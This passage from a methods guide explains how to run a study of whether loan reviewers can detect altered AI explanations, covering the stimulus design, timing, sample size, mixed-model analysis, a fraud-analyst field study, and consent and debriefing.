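A deadline should matter least when the explanation contains no sign of the manipulation. For example, more time with the misleading summary would not have helped the law students who trusted Lakkaraju and Bastani's bail model.

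## How to run a detection study

Researchers could directly test whether loan reviewers can detect that someone has removed the decisive feature from an explanation, and whether a deadline makes them worse at it. Loan reviewers are the bank staff who check an AI's recommendation before a customer gets an answer.

### A model whose reasons are known

The researchers need realistic loan applications and a model they fully understand. *A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making* (2021) used a public dataset of 614 home-loan applications with 11 features, including income, credit history, loan amount, gender and marital status. Researchers who use this dataset should drop gender and marital status before training the model. A reviewer who sees gender in an explanation may object that a bank shouldn't use it, and the researchers could mistake this objection for detection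 of tampering.

The reference explanation has to be faithful, because otherwise a participant who calls it false may be right. The easiest way to ensure this is to use a simple model and take the explanation directly from it. *Helpful, Misleading or Confusing* (2023), a plan for a user study, does this to guarantee that its explanations are truthful. For the loan study, a logistic regression would work well. Each feature's score is its weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the average value. The model adds these scores to the average applicant's score and approves the loan if the total is above zero.

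The researchers should still test every application by setting the decisive feature to its average value and running the model again. The total should change by exactly that feature's score, and the decision should reverse. This test catches programming mistakes and gives "decisive" an exact meaning. With a neural network, the researchers would have to rely on proxy tests of faithfulness, and they could not be sure that an objection to the reference explanation was a false alarm.

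The decisive feature should differ between applications. If it were always credit history, participants could learn to check only whether credit history appears in the explanation.

### Four versions of each explanation

Suppose the model rejects an applicant with a poor credit history. The researchers prepare four versions of the explanation. Participants see the decision, the starting score and the feature scores, but not the total. To keep the example short, the remaining features have scores of zero.

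| | Unaltered | Halved | Removed | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting score | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Credit history | −2.0 | −1.0 | – | 0.4 |
| Income | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.3 |
| Property area | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −2.0 |
| Loan amount | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0.6 |
| Total (hidden) | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

When the credit history score is missing, the other scores add up to an approval, although the model rejected the application. Participants can use this mismatch to detect the manipulation. A bank that wanted to deceive its reviewers would probably also adjust the other scores or leave out the starting score. The study therefore tests whether people notice this clue, and a more careful deception would be harder to catch.

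Halving the score leaves a smaller mismatch, so the researchers can see how detection changes with the size of the alteration. They also have to check that each alteration produces a mismatch. If they cut the credit history score by only a fifth, the total would be −0.1, which still fits the rejection, and a participant who accepted the explanation would not have missed anything.

The shuffled version assigns the same scores to features at random. The total still fits the decision, but a poor credit history now counts in the applicant's favour, which a loan reviewer should find absurd. People who catch the shuffled explanations but miss the removals probably know about lending and read the scores without checking whether they account for the decision. People who miss both may not be reading the explanations.

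The researchers prepare 80 applications in all four versions and divide them into four sets of 20. Each participant judges one set, with ten explanations unaltered, five without the decisive feature, three with that feature's score halved and two shuffled. The researchers rotate the versions within each set, which gives 20 arrangements per set, or 80 in total. One person judges each arrangement with a time limit and another judges it without one. Every application appears in every version, but nobody sees the same application twice. Differences between the items therefore can't distort the comparison, as they could in Rahimi and Jain's survey.

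### Noticing with and without a prompt

Participants review 12 other applications as they would at work before they hear anything about altered explanations. For each application, they accept the AI's decision, overrule it, or pass the application to a senior colleague, and they can write a note about anything that needs attention. Four applications have an unaltered explanation, four have an explanation that lacks the decisive feature, and four have no explanation.

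The applications without explanations show how participants decide when they know only the AI's decision. *Measure Utility, Gain Trust* (Davis, Glenski and colleagues, 2020) recommends comparing people who have an explanation with a randomly assigned group who don't. The loan study instead compares each person's decisions with and without explanations, which takes fewer participants.

To measure unprompted noticing, two people read the notes without knowing which version each participant saw. They count a note as a detection if the participant wrote that a reason is missing or that the reasons don't fit the decision. Similar notes about unaltered explanations are false alarms. Some participants will notice a problem without writing it down, so this measure is likely to be too low.

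The prompted part comes second because participants can't forget the warning once they've heard it. The researchers tell them that about half of the next 20 explanations have been altered. They state the proportion because participants would otherwise guess it, and their guesses would affect how readily they reported a change. For each explanation, participants answer yes or no to "Has anyone changed this explanation?" If they answer yes, they also say which feature looks wrong, since a person can correctly answer yes for the wrong reason. They receive the same bonus for recognising an altered explanation as for recognising an unaltered one, and don't learn how they did until the end.

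Participants also rate their confidence in each answer from 1 to 4. An accuracy of 60% could mean that people slightly suspect most altered explanations, or that they know the answer in a fifth of cases and guess in the rest (20% plus half of 80%). In the second case, the most confident answers should nearly always be right and the others should be close to chance.

If people detect more in the prompted part, either the warning or practice could be the cause. To separate the two, the researchers would need another group that hears the warning at the start. *Unconscious deception detection measured by finger skin temperature and indirect veracity judgments* found that a warning made no significant difference to how accurately people judged whether someone was lying (p = 0.27). A warning could well have a larger effect for explanations, because people already know that others lie, but few readers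 expect a bank's software to show them a false explanation.

### Participants, practice and the time limit

Participants recruited online are no substitute for loan reviewers, because they might accept a shuffled explanation that an experienced reviewer would reject. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) reports a study of credit-limit explanations with 320 people from Prolific, 81% of whom had less than moderate familiarity with applying for a credit limit. Researchers who can't find enough reviewers could run the study with the general public and repeat a smaller version with professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) recommends repeating studies with different groups. It also recommends objective measures of expertise, such as a short test of lending knowledge, because most studies only ask participants how much they think they know.

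Participants start with practice applications that have unaltered explanations. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) used eight practice loan requests before its eight main ones, which seems reasonable. Participants should also add up the scores in two or three examples to show that they understand how the scores lead to a decision. Otherwise, they may miss a removal only because they didn't know that the scores should add up.

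To set the time limit, the researchers run a pilot without one. Suppose the median answer in the prompted part takes 50 seconds and a quarter of answers take less than 30. A 30-second limit would then put pressure on most people but leave enough time to read the scores. A ten-second limit would mostly measure reading speed, and a two-minute limit would change almost nothing. When the time is up, the application disappears and the participant has to answer. If the researchers let people skip cases or threw out late answers, they would mainly lose data on the difficult cases.

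Each participant works either with the time limit throughout or without it, because people may keep hurrying after the limit is removed, as they did in Swaroop and colleagues' experiment. The researchers should also record response times, but only as additional information. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) describes them as easy to measure but very noisy.

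### How many people the study needs

*A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users* (2024) cites a survey by Peters and colleagues of 220 user studies in explainable AI, most of which gave no justification for their sample size. A sample size calculation starts with the smallest effect the researchers want to be able to detect.

Suppose this is an accuracy of 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. The usual aim is an 80% chance of a significant result (80% power) with a two-sided test at the 5% level. These choices correspond to the values 0.84 and 1.96 on the bell curve. The formula, which the online *One-Sample Proportion Calculator* credits to a 1981 textbook by Fleiss, gives

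n = [1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)]² / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 194

The study therefore needs 194 independent judgments. But ten judgments by one person aren't independent, because someone who does well on one explanation will probably do well on others. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, give a correction for trials that randomise whole groups of people, such as the patients of one clinic. It also works when the "group" is one person's answers. The researchers multiply the sample size by the design effect

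1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of judgments per person and ρ is the correlation between them. With ten judgments and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9. The study then needs about 369 judgments, or 37 people. The ten judgments here are the five removals and five of the unaltered explanations, so that guessing gives 50%.

The correlation is hard to know in advance. *Sample size calculations based on a difference in medians* assumes a correlation of 0.2 between ten measurements on the same patient. With that value, the loan study would need 55 people instead of 37. Collecting more judgments from each person reduces the number of people needed only up to a point. With a correlation of 0.1, the study would need 29 people if each made 20 judgments, and 20 people even if each made an unlimited number.

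Comparing two groups takes more people than comparing one group with chance, because the second group's accuracy is an estimate with its own error, whereas guessing gives exactly 50%. The table shows the number of people needed for several goals, again with ten judgments per person and a correlation of 0.1.

| Goal | Independent judgments | People |
|---|---|---|
| Tell 60% from guessing | 194 | 37 |
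| Tell 60% in one group from 50% in another | 385 per group | 74 per group |
| Tell 60% from 55% | 1,531 per group | 291 per group |
| Tell 80% from 70% | 291 per group | 56 per group |
| Show that accuracy is within 4 points of guessing | 1,350 | 257 |

If reviewers without a time limit are right 60% of the time, a study with 74 people per group can reliably detect the effect of a time limit only if the limit reduces them to guessing. Detecting a loss of half their advantage over guessing would take 291 per group. The researchers can avoid needing such a large sample by using the pilot to make the mismatches clearer, until untimed accuracy is around 80%. The 80 people per group that the arrangements require would then be enough to detect a drop to 70%. But the researchers will have partly chosen the untimed accuracy, so it is weak evidence of how well reviewers would do with other displays.

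These numbers are minimums. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a stricter significance level of 0.5%, which would raise the number of people from 37 to 63. It also warns that testing an interaction, such as whether the time limit harms new reviewers more than experienced ones, takes about four times as many people as testing a main effect.

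The formulas also don't account for differences between applications. Brysbaert and Stevens (2018), in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, explain that adding participants can't make up for having too few items. For experiments on reaction times, they recommend at least 1,600 observations per condition, for example from 40 people who each respond to 40 items. The loan study has 1,600 prompted judgments in each timing group, but only 400 of them concern removals, and the recommended number may differ for yes-or-no answers. Kumle, Võ and Draschkow (2021), in *Estimating power in (generalized) linear mixed models*, recommend simulation for this kind of design. The researchers would generate thousands of artificial datasets with the expected differences between people and applications, and count how often the planned analysis finds the effect.

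### Analysing the answers

Five removals per person are too few to calculate each person's sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c) reliably. A better option is a mixed model, a regression that estimates the average result together with the variation between people and between items. Zloteanu and Vuorre (2024), in *A Tutorial for Deception Detection Analysis*, show how to build signal detection theory into such a model. In the loan study, it would be

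z(p) = −c + d′x + u + vx + w

The variable p is the probability that a particular person calls a particular explanation altered, and x is ½ if the explanation is altered and −½ if it isn't. The terms u and v describe how far this person's leaning and sensitivity differ from the average, and w describes how suspicious this application looks regardless of version.

For example, if c is 0.3 and d′ is 1, an average person labels 58% of altered explanations and 21% of unaltered ones as altered. The researchers then let c and d′ differ between the timed and untimed groups. If c is 0.5 and d′ is 0.6 with the time limit, the hit rate falls to 42% and the false-alarm rate stays at 21%. People have become both less sensitive to alterations and more reluctant to call an explanation altered, so the researchers should report c and d′ separately.

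The mixed model uses information from the whole group to estimate each person's values, so a perfect score needs no special adjustment. It also represents uncertainty more accurately. Zloteanu and Vuorre apply it to artificial data based on a real experiment, with 106 people who each judged 40 videos of someone lying or telling the truth. Despite 4,240 judgments, the 95% interval for d′ ran from −0.35 to 0.38. One likely reason for the wide interval is that each video showed either a lie or the truth, so an honest speaker who looked shifty lowered everyone's apparent ability. The loan study should have less of this problem because each application appears in every version.

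Ignoring variation between items can produce false results. In *Some Evidence That Truth-Tellers Are More Attractive Than Liars*, the first study supported the researchers' hypotheses when they averaged over items but not when they used a mixed model. Later studies with more powerful designs found the effect with mixed models, so it may be real, but the first study was weaker evidence than it had seemed.

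Researchers should publish their analysis plan before collecting data. *How Analytic Approaches Shape Deception Detection Results* reanalysed 14 experiments on lie detection and found that different analyses of the same data could give inconsistent results. The plan should name a fallback analysis, because mixed models sometimes fail to reach a solution, as happened in the experiment on warnings and lie detection.

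The plan should also set the rules for excluding participants. They can reasonably be excluded for failing the practice questions, having technical faults, or answering too fast to have read the scores. They shouldn't be excluded for accepting the shuffled explanations, because removing people who detect poorly would inflate the measured detection rate. Attention checks shouldn't tell participants to give a wrong answer, which the hidden instruction in Spillner and colleagues' study did.

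To claim that reviewers can't detect the removals, the researchers would need an equivalence test on d′. With a margin of 0.2, or about four percentage points of accuracy, the test would need around 257 people. The planned 160 would probably be too few for this test, though they could be enough to show that reviewers do detect removals.

### What changes with professionals and real costs

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2024) tested explanations on three professional fraud analysts, who reviewed past transactions from a large online merchant. In an earlier study by Jesus and colleagues, the same analysts had made more accurate decisions with explanations. But half of the transactions in that study were fraudulent, and every mistake counted equally.

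Amarasinghe and colleagues used the actual fraud rate of 15% and let the analysts pass doubtful transactions to a senior colleague, as they could at work. The researchers measured the revenue lost through wrong decisions. They estimated that approving a fraudulent $100 purchase cost the merchant $300 and that blocking a genuine one cost about $80. The analysts reviewed 500 transactions under each of seven conditions. In two of these, the explanation consisted of randomly chosen features or of irrelevant details such as the last two digits of an internet address.

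| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Seconds per transaction | Accuracy | Frauds caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction only | 9.5% | 79.2 | 76.6% | 48.6% |
| With the model's risk score | 8.9% | 51.3 | 82.2% | 49.3% |
| Score and SHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 | 81.9% | 38.4% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 | 80.9% | 40.5% |
| Score and LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 | 83.2% | 38.7% |
| Score and random features | 9.0% | 56.3 | 82.7% | 38.7% |
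| Score and irrelevant details | 9.7% | 62.2 | 81.2% | 29.9% |

The risk score raised the analysts' accuracy significantly but hardly changed the revenue lost. It mainly stopped them from blocking genuine purchases, which was the cheaper mistake. None of the real explanations significantly improved their decisions compared with the score alone, and two of the three made them significantly slower.

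The analysts probably noticed that the random and irrelevant explanations were useless. They were less confident with these than with the real explanations, and their ratings of whether they had enough information were much lower, even lower than with no explanation. These two conditions came last, but ratings had been rising until then, so the order is unlikely to explain the drop. Yet the analysts passed no more transactions to a senior colleague than before. A study that recorded only decisions would have missed the drop in ratings, which is a good reason for the loan study to record decisions and also ask about the explanations.

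Realistic conditions also make the results less precise. At a fraud rate of 15%, 500 transactions contain only about 75 frauds, so the differences in the last column are hard to interpret. The order of the conditions may also have affected the results, since the analysts had time to learn to ignore poor explanations. Three analysts are too few to show how fraud analysts behave in general, although they were all that were available for that system.

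The prompted part of the loan study could measure which alterations reviewers can detect, and a later trial at work could measure which ones they notice during normal work. If one explanation in a hundred were altered, a reviewer would have to see about 500 applications to encounter five alterations. Bonuses in that trial should reflect how much each kind of mistake costs the bank and its customers.

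### Consent and debriefing

Participants in the unprompted part believe that all the explanations are genuine, so the study involves deception. The American Psychological Association's ethics code allows deception only if the value of the research justifies it and the researchers have no workable alternative. Warning participants would defeat the purpose of the unprompted part. The prompted part needs no deception, so researchers who only want to know what people can detect when they look for manipulation should leave the unprompted part out.

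The consent form can say that some of the information may be inaccurate and that the researchers will explain the full purpose at the end. This may make some participants more watchful, but it lets them decide whether to take part on those terms. The applications should be old or invented, so no one's loan depends on the answers. If a bank recruits its own staff, it should not see individual results, since employees might otherwise fear for their jobs.

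Under the ethics code, researchers should also explain the deception as early as they can and let participants withdraw their data. A general statement that "some explanations were false" is not enough, because a reviewer who has seen several explanations that omit credit history may go back to work believing that credit history matters less than it does. Spitzer and colleagues' experiment found some signs that people had learned false facts about architecture from wrong explanations. The researchers should show each participant the altered explanations they saw beside the originals and name the feature that decided each case. They can then ask a few questions to check whether the correction worked.

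### Reporting checklist

*Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025), a survey of user studies, calls for standard reporting guidelines. Until these exist, a report on a detection study should include at least the items below, several of which also appear in *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting AI evaluations.

- **Participants:** how many took part, how the researchers recruited and paid them, and what they knew about the subject and about AI
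- **Reference explanation:** the model, the explanation method and the test of faithfulness
- **Alterations:** what changed, by how much, and what clue remained for participants to find
- **Items:** how many there were, who checked that they were realistic, and which versions of each one participants saw
- **Questions:** the exact wording, what participants knew about the alterations and their frequency, and any feedback or bonus
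- **Time:** the limit, the pilot data behind it, and what happened when time ran out
- **Sample size:** the smallest effect of interest, the power, and the assumed correlation within a person
- **Results:** hits, false alarms, d′ and c for each kind of alteration, with confidence intervals and the variation between people and between items
- **Decisions made in advance:** the main analysis, exclusions and equivalence margin, with any later changes
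- **Debriefing:** what participants learned, when they learned it, and whether they still held false beliefs afterwards
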